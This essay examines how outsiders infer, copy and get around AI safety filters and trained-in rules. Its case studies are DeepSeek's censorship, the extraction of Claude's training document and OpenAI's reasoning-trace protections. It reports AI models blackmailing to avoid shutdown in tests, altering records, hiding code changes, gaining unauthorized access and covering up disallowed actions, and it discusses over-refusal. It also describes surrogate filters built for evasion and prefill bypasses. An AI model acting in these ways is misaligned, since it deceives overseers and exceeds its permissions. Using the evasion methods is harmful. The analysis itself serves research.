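The share of requests refused also differs from the harm prevented. In the realistic test, the filter blocked 28 to 30 requests but reduced the number of successful attacks by only 9 to 20, so roughly one to two thirds of the blocked requests would otherwise have succeeded. Zhang and colleagues had to run the same models without the filter to find this out.

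A company can tell its filter's blocks from its model's refusals without extra work, because the filter replaces the reply with a fixed message. Outsiders have to infer the difference. Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, inferred it by comparing a system's status codes, wording and response times for harmless and harmful prompts. On new prompts, they distinguished the two with an average F1 score of 98%.

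Mindgard's *Behind the Refusal* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own company, reports that the tests covered 162 set-ups, which combined nine filters, six ways of reporting a block and three models. Detecting a filter took 40 prompts per set-up and always succeeded. A method that used only status codes and other HTTP signals found the filter in 67% of cases. A language model that read only the replies found it in 86%, but also reported a filter in a third of the systems that had none.

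These were test systems, and filter refusals might be harder to tell from model refusals if a company made them all look alike. Still, the result suggests that Yao and colleagues could have sorted the refusals first, then trained one surrogate of the filter and another of the model.

### Copying a filter on its own

A simpler way to isolate a filter is to query it with no chat model behind it. OpenAI offers its omni-moderation filter as a separate service, and Google does the same with Perspective. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (2026), Becker, Jongen and colleagues trained copies of both and of the open classifier TweetHate, repeating an experiment from *HateBench* (2025) by Shen, Wu and colleagues.

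The copies were trained on around 6,000 texts about groups such as religions and nationalities, together with each filter's decisions on them. Language models had written the texts, some of which were hateful. On texts held back from training, the copies matched the filter's decision 92% to 95% of the time. Both commercial services are free to query. Perspective's free tier allows one request per second, so labelling all 7,800 or so texts in the collection would take a little over two hours.

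Becker and colleagues also measured how often the copies were right. One copy of omni-moderation agreed with the filter on 92% of texts but with human labels on only 85%. The filter itself agrees with the human labels on about 85% of the collection. These figures imply that the filter and the copy were both wrong on about 11% of texts, whereas independent errors would have coincided on about 2%. The copy therefore reproduced around three quarters of the filter's mistakes, though this is a rough estimate because the copy's figures come from only a fifth of the collection. Shared mistakes are good evidence of copying, since a second competent filter would make different ones.

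A copy of a filter can also help an attacker evade the real one. Becker and colleagues found that texts altered to pass a copy often passed the real filter too, with very few queries to it. Attacks aimed directly at a filter mostly took more than 100 queries per text.

These high rates come from a narrow task. It covered only hate speech, whereas ChatGPT's policy covers many subjects, and the training and test texts came from the same collection. Becker and colleagues also didn't copy a model's trained-in refusals for comparison. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues did copy such refusals, but they needed the model's weights. The rates of 92% to 95% therefore show that outsiders can copy a simple filter with few resources, but they don't show that filters are easier to copy than models.

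### Identifying the filter instead

An outsider who can work out which filter a system runs may not need to copy it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, devised a test to detect four open-weight filters: WildGuard and three versions of Llama Guard. For each filter, they prepared prompts that it wrongly flags as unsafe but other filters pass. A system that refuses most of one filter's prompts probably runs that filter.

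Yang and colleagues built 11 systems around Llama 3.1 and another 11 around GPT-4o. In each group, one system had no filter and each of the other ten had a different one. The test gave the right answer every time, whether the filter checked inputs or outputs. It was also right for all 36 systems in a further experiment that combined input and output filters, and it recognised two filters that other developers had made by training Llama Guard further.

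Outsiders need only 2 bits of information to identify which of four equally likely filters a company uses. If that filter is open-weight, they can then download it. A small leak about the system layout can therefore reveal most of the decision boundary, unless the company has changed the threshold or retrained the filter. Trained-in refusals have the same weakness if a company builds its product on an open-weight model, because researchers also have methods for identifying the underlying model.

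The test needs a candidate filter for comparison. Yang and colleagues left fully proprietary filters to future work, so their results don't show whether anyone could identify ChatGPT's filters.

### Defences and who pays for them

Yao and colleagues suggest three defences against copying but tested none of them. A company could monitor requests for signs of probing, withhold or blur its replies to suspicious requests, or keep changing its policy.

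Monitoring, including batch-level monitoring, doesn't affect most users, but it can flag people who have good reasons to ask many borderline questions, such as safety researchers. If one account in 100,000 belongs to a copier and the monitor wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000, it will flag about 100 honest accounts for every copier.

*Safe responses matter* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, attributes much of the existing over-refusal to filters that judge a request without seeing the answer. In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues found that the defence with the best safety score on Google's Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of comparable harmless requests.

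Withholding a verdict can also help the copier. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) analyses classifiers that may do this. If attackers already know the boundary and want to get just past it, the best defence is to withhold verdicts on requests close to it. But if attackers are still looking for the boundary, they can infer from each withheld verdict that it is near and close in on it, much like guessing a number from hints of "higher" and "lower".

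Gaikwad calculated how many queries it takes to reconstruct the boundary with an error of ε. Let d be the classifier family's VC dimension, a measure of how complicated its boundaries can be. Leaving aside constants and smaller factors, a copier needs about d/ε queries without these hints and d log(1/ε) with them. For an error of 1%, 1/ε is 100 and log₂(1/ε) is about 7, so the hints reduce the number of queries by a factor of around 15. For an error of 0.1%, the factor is about 100.

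Changing the policy often would make old copies less accurate, but requests that used to work would start failing for developers who build on the system. Small changes may also achieve little. Becker and colleagues found that attacks succeeded only about 5 percentage points less often against omni-moderation than against the OpenAI filter it replaced. OpenAI presumably didn't design that update to prevent copying, so a change made for that purpose might work better.

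### A fair comparison

To find out whether filters or trained-in values reveal more of a safety policy, researchers would have to enforce the same written policy on the same model in different ways. They could start with an open model that has had no refusal training. They would add a separate filter based on the policy to one version, and train another to refuse according to the policy, without a filter. A third version would have both safeguards, to test how they interact, and a fourth would have neither, as a baseline.

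Before copying begins, the versions with safeguards should match each other in the share of harmful requests they refuse and in the share of harmless requests they refuse, since how much a copier learns from a reply depends on how often the system refuses. They should also all refuse with the same apology, so that copiers learn only from whether the system refuses. A second round could restore the usual error codes and explanations and measure how much more copiers learn from them.

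Every copier would then get the same untrained surrogate and the same budget, for example 5,000 requests, with repeated requests counted. Oliynyk (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, proposed common standards of this kind for studies that copy image classifiers and expects them to carry over to other fields. A suitable score would be the surrogate's agreement with the system on new prompts, A, adjusted for what it could predict before training:

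gain = (A_after − A_before) / (1 − A_before).

If agreement rises from 80% (A_before) to 92% (A_after), the gain is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6, so the surrogate has learned 60% of what it was missing. Yao and colleagues report neither A_before nor A_after, so the gain can't be calculated from their figures.

High agreement would show that a copier had found the decision boundary, but not that it had found the text of the rules. To test for the text, the researchers could add an arbitrary rule to the policy, such as a ban on questions about glassblowing, and ask the copiers to write down every rule they had found. An arbitrary rule is a better test than a ban on bomb-making, which anyone could guess.

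The researchers should measure resistance to jailbreaks separately, with the same number of attempts against each version. They should count the harmful answers that get through rather than the refusals, because a filter can block many requests that the model would have refused anyway.

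## DeepSeek R1: political restrictions in the app and in the weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to setting up such a comparison by accident. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, both in an app and as weights anyone could download. Both versions restricted answers about Chinese politics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, confirms that its official service adds an external "risk control system" to the model. People who run the weights on their own computers don't have that system, so any restriction they meet must come from the model itself. Yao and colleagues couldn't separate the filter from the model this way when they copied DeepSeek from outside.

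### Answers that vanished

PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) reports that a user asked the app which famous picture shows a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. The app named "Tank Man", gave the date as June 5, 1989, and had just written "Tiananmen" when a message replaced the text: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

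The timing varied. In Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, the app showed one full answer before replacing it with the same message. When the testers sent the prompt again in a new chat, the app answered and left the text on the screen. When they asked about the Tiananmen Square massacre, the app apologized at once, and either a filter or the model could have produced that apology.

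Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, settled such questions by recording the data that five Chinese chatbots sent to the browser. In March 2025 they asked each service 80 questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times per version. DeepSeek's website was then running V3, the general-purpose model DeepSeek had used to build R1. It blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once. About 62% of its 230 blocks came after the answer had begun, and the rest came earlier, either as soon as the question arrived or after a web search.

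DeepSeek had usually sent most of an answer to the user's computer before withdrawing it. The cut-off answers were on average almost as long as the complete ones. DeepSeek also sent the finish reason "content_filter", which Azure also uses, so anyone who inspected the traffic could tell a block from a refusal by the model.

### The restrictions that came with the download

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 still censored topics when run locally. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, an early paper from February 2025, had reported that the censorship seemed to disappear. For *R1dacted*, the researchers gathered questions on topics that are sensitive in China and removed any that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful, because many prompts about Chinese politics are also dangerous for reasons other than their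 politics. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had declined about 83% of the prompts in an existing collection on Chinese politics. From the remaining questions, the researchers kept the 10,030 in English that R1 censored.

Only 2.7% of R1's replies to these were open refusals, and the other 97.3% were stock answers favourable to China. When asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China and that reunification would surely come.

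The researchers had selected these questions because R1 censored them, so they wrote a second set to measure how often R1 censors sensitive questions, with 30 questions on each of 96 topics. R1 censored every question on 66 topics and more than 90% of the questions on another 20. When the researchers translated the original 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

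Naseh and colleagues also tested how much training such a restriction takes. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and it also began to censor other Chinese political topics that the 30 examples hadn't covered. A trained-in restriction can therefore extend beyond the topics its developer chose, and an outsider who tests which questions the model censors may attribute to the developer rules that it never wrote.

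### What a withdrawn answer gives away

Like the cut-off answers on Azure, a withdrawn answer shows that a separate filter intervened. It also reveals some of the forbidden content, because the user has already read it. PetaPixel's readers learned the photograph's name and date from the answer that DeepSeek withdrew.

The point where the text stops also reveals something about the filter's decision boundary. Suppose a filter checks a 300-word answer after every 20 words. It can block at any of 15 checks or not at all, so one request has 16 possible outcomes and can yield up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A filter that checks the whole answer before showing any of it yields at most one bit. The user also knows that the text passed every earlier check, so the trigger is probably in the last 20 words or in how they combine with the earlier text. The cut may lag behind the check, which makes the trigger's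 location less certain.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that was explaining research on DeepSeek's censorship when its reply broke off in the middle of a technical description. A stock sentence in Chinese followed, proposing a change of subject. The software displayed only "An unknown error occurred", so readers could learn far more from the unfinished text than from the error message.

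Visible drafts also help to explain why output filters seem erratic. Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek's input blocks recurred in all five attempts, but across the five services, only 29 of the 349 questions that triggered an output block did so every time. The model writes a new answer on each attempt, and only some answers contain something that triggers the filter. "Who is the leader of China?" was blocked unusually often on DeepSeek because the answer naturally includes Xi Jinping's name. Someone who saw only the final apology, and not the drafts, might conclude that the filter was random rather than that it had checked different texts.

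The wording of a refusal can also show whether it came from the model or the app's filter. In Ablove and colleagues' tests, V3's own refusals always used the same two sentences, starting with "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." Naseh and colleagues quote the same two sentences from R1. Anyone with the weights can learn how a model refuses and then recognize its refusals in the app, where the filter uses a different message.

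The filter's criteria are harder to establish. Ablove and colleagues found that every question blocked at the input contained a word or combination of words that triggered the block by itself, so they could recover parts of a keyword list. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* describes a different pattern in November 2025, when DeepSeek was still deleting answers in mid-sentence. After asking hundreds of questions about labour rights, the testers concluded that the system filtered by meaning. It let through descriptions of strikes but withdrew text about independent unions as lasting organizations. Both findings could be right, since one concerns questions and the other answers, and they are eight months apart. Gazzetta gives no counts, so its account of the boundary is best treated as a hypothesis.

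Researchers got past both layers without much difficulty. Ablove and colleagues eventually obtained answers to every question that the input or output filters had blocked, with experts helping to choose the terms to test. Naseh and colleagues used an automated method, which requires control over how the reply begins, to get R1 to reason and answer in 97.9% of their 10,030 cases. These rates don't show which layer is easier to bypass, because the two teams used different questions and different amounts of human effort.

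### What a slanted answer hides

A user who gets a refusal can at least suspect that a rule applied. A slanted answer ends normally and looks like any other, so a user who doesn't know the subject has no reason to suspect a rule. A filter that can only block answers cannot produce a slanted one.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and gave a completely inaccurate answer about 22% of the time. GPT-4o refused none of the questions. Some of the inaccurate answers from Chinese models disputed the question's premise, some left out the key facts, and some were made up. For example, one model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

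An invention like that could result from a rule or from ignorance, and a single reply doesn't show which. The models from outside China also gave completely inaccurate answers 6% to 10% of the time. If DeepSeek made ordinary mistakes at the same rate, those mistakes would account for between a quarter and a half of its inaccurate answers.

Repeating a question sometimes exposes the slant. Ablove and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen five times why foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed. One answer called it a normal rotation of officials, while the other four cited reports of an affair. Repeating questions works less well with R1, which censored every question on most of the topics Naseh and colleagues tested.

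R1's written reasoning is a better clue, because R1 normally reasons at length before answering, but the reasoning section was empty in the censored replies that Naseh and colleagues collected. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found the same pattern in a smaller model derived from R1. The reasoning was empty in 96% of that model's refusals, but only 60% of its replies with empty reasoning were refusals. The others included short harmless answers and longer ones that followed the official line.

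In other cases the reasoning contained what the answer left out. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used DeepSeek's paid interface for developers to ask R1 about 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. Four topics returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, and eight returned a blank reply. For another 72 topics, the answer contained none of the keywords from the question, although the reasoning had used at least one. This did not happen with any of the 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

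That measure misses many slanted answers. A reply that repeats the official position on Taiwan passes the keyword test because it mentions Taiwan. This may explain why Qiu and colleagues found far less censorship than Naseh and colleagues did. Qiu and colleagues' second test is harder to interpret. They gave R1's reasoning to V3, treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given, and found that R1's real answers often lacked words such as "objective", "dimension" and "comment". But V3 received the reasoning as a bare prompt, so it may have been reviewing the reasoning instead of answering the question, and a review would contain those words.

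A company can remove these clues by hiding the reasoning. Users would then have to check the answer against other sources, as they would when a provider quietly weakens answers on any other subject.

### Listing the topics a model refuses

All these studies started with questions that the researchers already expected to be sensitive. Rager and colleagues instead tried to get a list of sensitive topics from the model itself. In outline, they prompt a model to name topics it avoids, send it requests about each one to check whether it refuses, and use the confirmed topics to look for more.

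They validated the method on Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose public safety training data covers 36 topics. With a budget of 1,000 prompts, the method recovered 31 topics according to the paper's abstract, but the results by category add up to 30, which matches the reported recall of 83%. Asking the model what it refuses recovered 28 topics with fewer prompts.

Both approaches found all 16 topics that concerned harm, such as privacy and misinformation. These are easy to guess, and most models refuse them. The method missed less obvious topics, including requests that the model share a dream and limits on style and length. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the method would find an arbitrary rule, such as the ban on questions about glassblowing suggested earlier.

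The method was more useful on the R1 derivative, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Direct questions did not reveal its political restrictions, but the crawl found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests, censorship and the COVID-19 pandemic. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B refused none of these topics. DeepSeek hasn't published its training data, so nobody can calculate what share of the refused topics the crawl found.

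The researchers also examined R1-1776, a version that the search company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity used 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. At full numerical precision, the 70-billion-parameter version refused none of the political topics. When Rager and colleagues compressed its weights to 8 bits each, a common way to save memory, it refused ten groups of these topics. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving a compressed version to customers, and it fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

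Perplexity's own tests on a fixed set of questions had missed this. Rounding the weights adds no information about Chinese politics, so the restriction must have survived the retraining in some form. An outsider who identifies the restrictions in one set of weights can therefore be wrong about those in a compressed copy.

Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in R1-1776 on any of their 10,030 prompts, perhaps because they tested a different size of the model or tested it after the fix. A second disagreement is harder to explain. They report that the 70-billion-parameter R1 derivative censored only 0.15% of their prompts, while Rager and colleagues found that it refused whole groups of political topics. The two teams used different prompts, but neither tested whether that explains the difference.

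The crawl also looks only for refusals. In the full R1, open refusals made up 2.7% of the censored replies that Naseh and colleagues collected, so a list of refused topics could omit much of what the model restricts. The method also requires control over the start of the model's reply, which anyone with the weights has but most hosted services, including OpenAI's, didn't offer in 2025.

### How far the two layers can be compared

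The evidence on DeepSeek comes from three different models. Ablove and colleagues measured the filter in front of V3, Naseh and colleagues mainly studied the full R1, and Rager and colleagues studied the smaller derivative. An output filter can act only on what the model writes, so the number of withdrawn answers depends on the model's training as well as the filter's rules. When Naseh and colleagues gave V3 the prompts that R1 had censored, V3 censored only 13% of them, so the filter had more to withdraw from V3 than it would have had from R1.

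*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, though a small one. When the researchers used Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, through Moonshot's own interface, 20 questions were rejected as "high risk." All 20 were answered when the researchers sent the same requests through another company's proxy, which passed them to Moonshot's servers. The model was the same, so the blocks must have come from a filter on the direct route. The researchers concluded that a refusal rate describes both a model and the route used to reach it.

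Ablove and colleagues also note that all five services had changed since January 2025, so their figures describe DeepSeek's website only during one week of March.

Outsiders also knew much of the policy before they sent any requests. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism, and companies must pass a security assessment before they release a public service. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that these rules caused the censorship, but researchers could still use the rules to choose what to test. Someone who is already 95% sure that DeepSeek will restrict a question about Tiananmen gains only H(0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits on average from finding out. Researchers learned more from details that the rules don't specify, such as the block on a plain question about who leads the country. Rager and colleagues'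 method can in principle find such details without a starting list of topics, although they too compared R1's results with published accounts of Chinese censorship.

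## Claude Opus 4.5 recites a document it was trained on

Researchers had to infer DeepSeek R1's political rules from its answers, but in November 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write out a long description of the values Anthropic wanted Claude to have. The text wasn't part of the system prompt. Anthropic soon confirmed that it had trained the model on a real document, and in January 2026 it published a longer version as Claude's constitution.

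### Ten answers and a confirmation

*Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Weiss's account of extracting Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt on the day of the model's release. Weiss noticed a section called "soul_overview" in several outputs. Claude models since Claude 4 had often invented parts of their system prompts, so this section could have been invented too, but it was oddly specific. Weiss regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference he found was one missing remark in parentheses.

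Willison didn't report the find until Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed it. Askell wrote that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She called most of the extracted versions "pretty faithful to the underlying document", though not always completely accurate. Anthropic's staff had nicknamed the document the "soul doc", and Claude had evidently picked up the name.

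Willison gives the length of the recovered text as 14,000 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, and 14,000 tokens is very roughly 10,000 English words, so accounts that give a figure near 10,000 may be giving the length in words. The published constitution is about two and a half times as long. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, puts it at more than 20,000 words, and Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt. Those figures make the recovered text about four times as long as the system prompt, so it is very unlikely to have come from that prompt.

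Rando and colleagues could check their guesses about Stable Diffusion's filter against the stored vectors. Outsiders can't check the recovered soul document this way, because Anthropic was still revising it and published a later version, but they can compare the recovered text with the published one. The version on Anthropic's website in late 2026, Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, opens with the same argument that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. The two passages share 32 consecutive words, including a pointer to another Anthropic page.

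The recovered and published texts also differ in other phrases. The recovered text attributes unsafe behaviour partly to "explicitly or subtly wrong values", while the published text has "overtly or subtly harmful values". Anthropic's mission is to develop "safe, beneficial, and understandable" AI in the recovered text, and to see the world safely through the transition to transformative AI in the published one. Any of these differences could be an edit by Anthropic or a mistake by the model.

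### How training stores a text

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time. For each token x_t in a training document, the model calculates a probability from the tokens before it. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

which means making the actual next token more likely. After one pass over a document, a model usually retains only the gist. If the same wording comes up many times, the probability of each correct token can approach 1, and the model can then write out the document from its opening words. The weights contain no readable copy, only numbers that make each next token nearly certain.

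To recite a long passage exactly, a model must give each correct token a very high probability. At 90% per token, it will almost never get through 1,000 tokens without an error. To succeed half the time, it needs an average of about 99.93%. Training on paraphrases alone is unlikely to produce such precision, so Anthropic probably trained Opus 4.5 on the same wording repeatedly.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that Anthropic has applied to every production model since Opus 4.5. In one of them, language models write many documents about the constitution, and Claude trains on these much as it trained on ordinary text in pretraining. The researchers also turned the documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude gives the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less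 than models trained on the chats. The researchers think this is because models already learn facts from documents, whereas the chats may teach the assistant to make things up when someone asks about its values.

### What matching answers prove

Ten matching answers are good evidence of memory if the model was free to vary its words. Suppose an outsider initially sees a 10% chance that the model has memorised the text. If an invented text would come out the same ten times in only 1 case in 1,000, and a memorised one almost always, the probability of memory rises to

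0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 99%.

At temperature zero, however, a model always picks the most likely next token, so it repeats made-up text as reliably as memorized text. Matching answers are then no evidence either way, and the probability stays at 10%. Ten replies at the same point in one conversation are also weaker evidence than ten fresh conversations, because they all build on the same earlier text.

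Even if a model has memorised the text it recites, that text may not be the company's rules. Models also memorise software licences and song lyrics, and Anthropic's training documents include fiction about well-behaved AIs. An outsider can test a suspected policy document by asking the model for it from different starting points, and by asking an older model that was trained before the document existed.

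The published constitution later provided stronger evidence. A model inventing the passage, with an even chance of guessing each word correctly, would produce the 32 shared words about once in four billion attempts. Unless the sentence had already appeared in public, the model must have learned it from Anthropic's document.

### Why a filter can't recite its rules

A separate filter that returns only a verdict can't leak its rules this way. Shannon estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 10,000-word text holds around 50,000 bits. An outsider would need at least 50,000 yes/no verdicts to get that much information. Those verdicts would also cover only the outsider's own test requests, so they would reveal part of the filter's decision boundary but none of the policy's text.

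Some filters are language models and may have memorised a policy in training. But if the company shows users only the filter's verdict, they never see any text the filter could write. Outsiders recovered rule text from Stable Diffusion's filter only because they had its files.

Trained-in refusals don't always reveal the text of the rules either, because a model that learned to refuse only from examples has no policy document to recite. The risk arises when a company trains a model on the written policy itself, as Anthropic did and OpenAI does with some of its models.

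### Principles without a boundary

The constitution explains Anthropic's reasons at length but rarely makes clear which requests Claude will refuse. Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and they accept that this makes Claude less predictable and harder to evaluate. The constitution does set a few hard constraints, such as never giving "significant uplift" to a bioweapons attack, but readers still have to guess how much help is significant.

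One of their examples shows how far the right answer depends on context. A user claims to be a nurse and asks about medications and potential overdoses, and Claude has no way to check the claim. The recommended response depends on the system prompt that the developer has written:

| Developer's system prompt | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| None | Probably share the information, perhaps with advice to take care |
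| Warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable | Probably decline |
| Describes work with intensive-care teams | Be more willing to share |
| Describes an unrelated job, such as customer service | Probably hesitate and suggest better resources |
| Describes a general assistant | Probably share, perhaps with a note on safety and mental health |

Readers learn which facts move the boundary and in which direction, but not where it is. If the system prompt described a pharmacy's delivery service, two careful readers could easily predict different answers.

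The constitution is clearer about the purchasing clerk who wanted glass tubes for measuring toxic gas. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to treat a request as harmful because of its superficial features, so refusing the clerk would be a mistake by Anthropic's own standard. The clerk can cite the text when complaining about a refusal, but can't use it to predict whether Claude will refuse.

### From the text to behaviour

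Kutasov and colleagues tested whether models that know the constitution also act on it. Their main tests place a model in a fictional dilemma, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The experimental models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less.

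This correlation doesn't show that recall improves behaviour. The models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of text, and more training could have improved both separately. Kutasov and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved recall of the constitution without improving the answers to open questions, and they couldn't fully explain why.

Models also answered differently depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude believes or what the model itself believes. Even Opus 4.5, which had recited the document, showed this gap. In a related test, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A model can therefore know the constitution as a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

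The constitution seems to affect behaviour most when the training data apply it to particular cases. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptation in dilemmas like those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They got much better results with a tenth as much text, in which the assistant advised users who faced dilemmas. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 times as high. Outsiders who have only the constitution lack these worked examples, which probably reveal more about how Claude applies it.

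All these tests measured what a model does when it is tempted to misbehave, not which user requests it refuses, so they can't show how well people could predict Claude's decision boundary from the constitution. A direct test would ask people to predict Claude's responses to borderline requests, with half of them reading the constitution first. If the readers predicted no better than the others, they would have learned nothing new about the boundary from it.

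Recent evidence from Anthropic is another reason for caution. After the company had made progress on the blackmail tests, researchers writing on its alignment blog still found agents in simulated workplaces that altered records or hid a code change.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computers during security evaluations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so more depended on their trained-in values. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task,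 two traits nobody would have predicted from the constitution.

A single text also can't capture differences between models and languages. Anthropic wrote one constitution for all its general-access models, but *Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, 2026), an analysis of 300,000 conversations, found that the values Claude expresses vary by model and language.

### What to publish and what to keep private

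Anthropic argues in *Claude's new constitution* that publishing the constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours were intended and which weren't. People who tested DeepSeek R1 had no published standard for telling deliberate restrictions from accidental ones.

A published rule can also commit a company to making its model's refusals visible. Under the constitution, Claude doesn't have to explain why it refuses, but it should make clear that it isn't helping and shouldn't pass off a deliberately weak answer as its best. Anyone who catches Claude giving a slanted answer like R1's on Taiwan can therefore cite the rule it broke.

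The early leak probably did Anthropic little harm. Askell wrote that the company already intended to release the full document, and Anthropic later put the constitution in the public domain. The recovered text gave only general advice on resisting prompt injections, such as being sceptical of messages that claim special permissions. Willison thought this training might help explain why Opus 4.5 resisted such attacks better than other models.

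The case for secrecy is stronger for detailed thresholds. Suppose a company allows general questions about a dangerous subject but refuses those above a certain level of technical detail. Most honest users never need to know the exact threshold, but someone seeking forbidden material who knew it could keep each request just below it. Developers still need to know which subjects the safeguards cover, as the people who built apps on Stable Diffusion did, but a company can publish a list of those subjects without the thresholds.

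Askell and Carlsmith allow this kind of secrecy. They write that Anthropic may give Claude more specific guidelines, for example on medical advice, ambiguous cybersecurity requests or known jailbreak patterns, and may use some of them in training without publishing them widely. They add that the published principles should be able to explain every such guideline. Outsiders can't check this directly for guidelines they haven't seen.

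If Anthropic trains Claude on the wording of a private guideline, however, a user may get Claude to recite it, as Weiss did with the soul document. Training on examples of the desired behaviour would leave less text to recite, though outsiders could still look for the boundary by testing prompts. A secret threshold is safer in a separate filter that returns only verdicts. Keeping the threshold there also fits Kerckhoffs's principle, since a filter is easy to change.

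## OpenAI's written rules, inside the model and outside it

Anthropic trained Claude on one long document about its values, while OpenAI writes separate safety specifications for subjects such as privacy and illegal activity. OpenAI's reasoning models learn these specifications during training. Its gpt-oss-safeguard, a filter released in 2025, instead reads a written policy each time it checks a text.

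### Rules the model has to remember

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 to make reasoning models think about a written policy before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the models learn the text of the specifications and identify the relevant passages in their reasoning. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the training works.

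Each training prompt belongs to a safety category, and each category has its own specification. OpenAI adds the specification to the prompt, tells a reasoning model to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A judge model, also given the specification, discards examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model to produce the recorded reasoning and answer from the original prompt, without the specification. Because the reasoning refers to the rules, the model has to learn them. In a final stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for refusing when it should.

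Claude Opus 4.5 could recite its training document almost word for word. OpenAI's method trains a model to cite the rules in its reasoning, so the model can probably recall the clauses that come up often much better than the rest.

Those clauses could surface in the hidden reasoning, in a summary of it, or in the refusal. Yuan and colleagues print some of the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model about a request involving fireworks. o3 described the content as "probably disallowed", put a clause about weapons in quotation marks, and concluded that the policy required a refusal. The visible answer was "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The clause in the hidden reasoning may not match OpenAI's exact wording, since o3 was quoting from memory.

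OpenAI normally shows users a summary instead of the model's full reasoning. If a summary mentioned a check against the weapons policy, the user would learn which rule had applied but not its contents.

Some outsiders have tried to get the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that the company stopped one such operation, which had been active since July 2026. It apparently aimed to copy the models' abilities, but it would also have exposed any policy text in the reasoning. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, cites an internal test from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* in which attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, an attacker would need about 350 independent attempts for an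 even chance of success, and batch-level monitoring could detect that activity.

Classifiers provide part of the protection by checking what the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning. These separate filters help keep the trained-in rules secret. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need to see it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

### Partial answers instead of refusals

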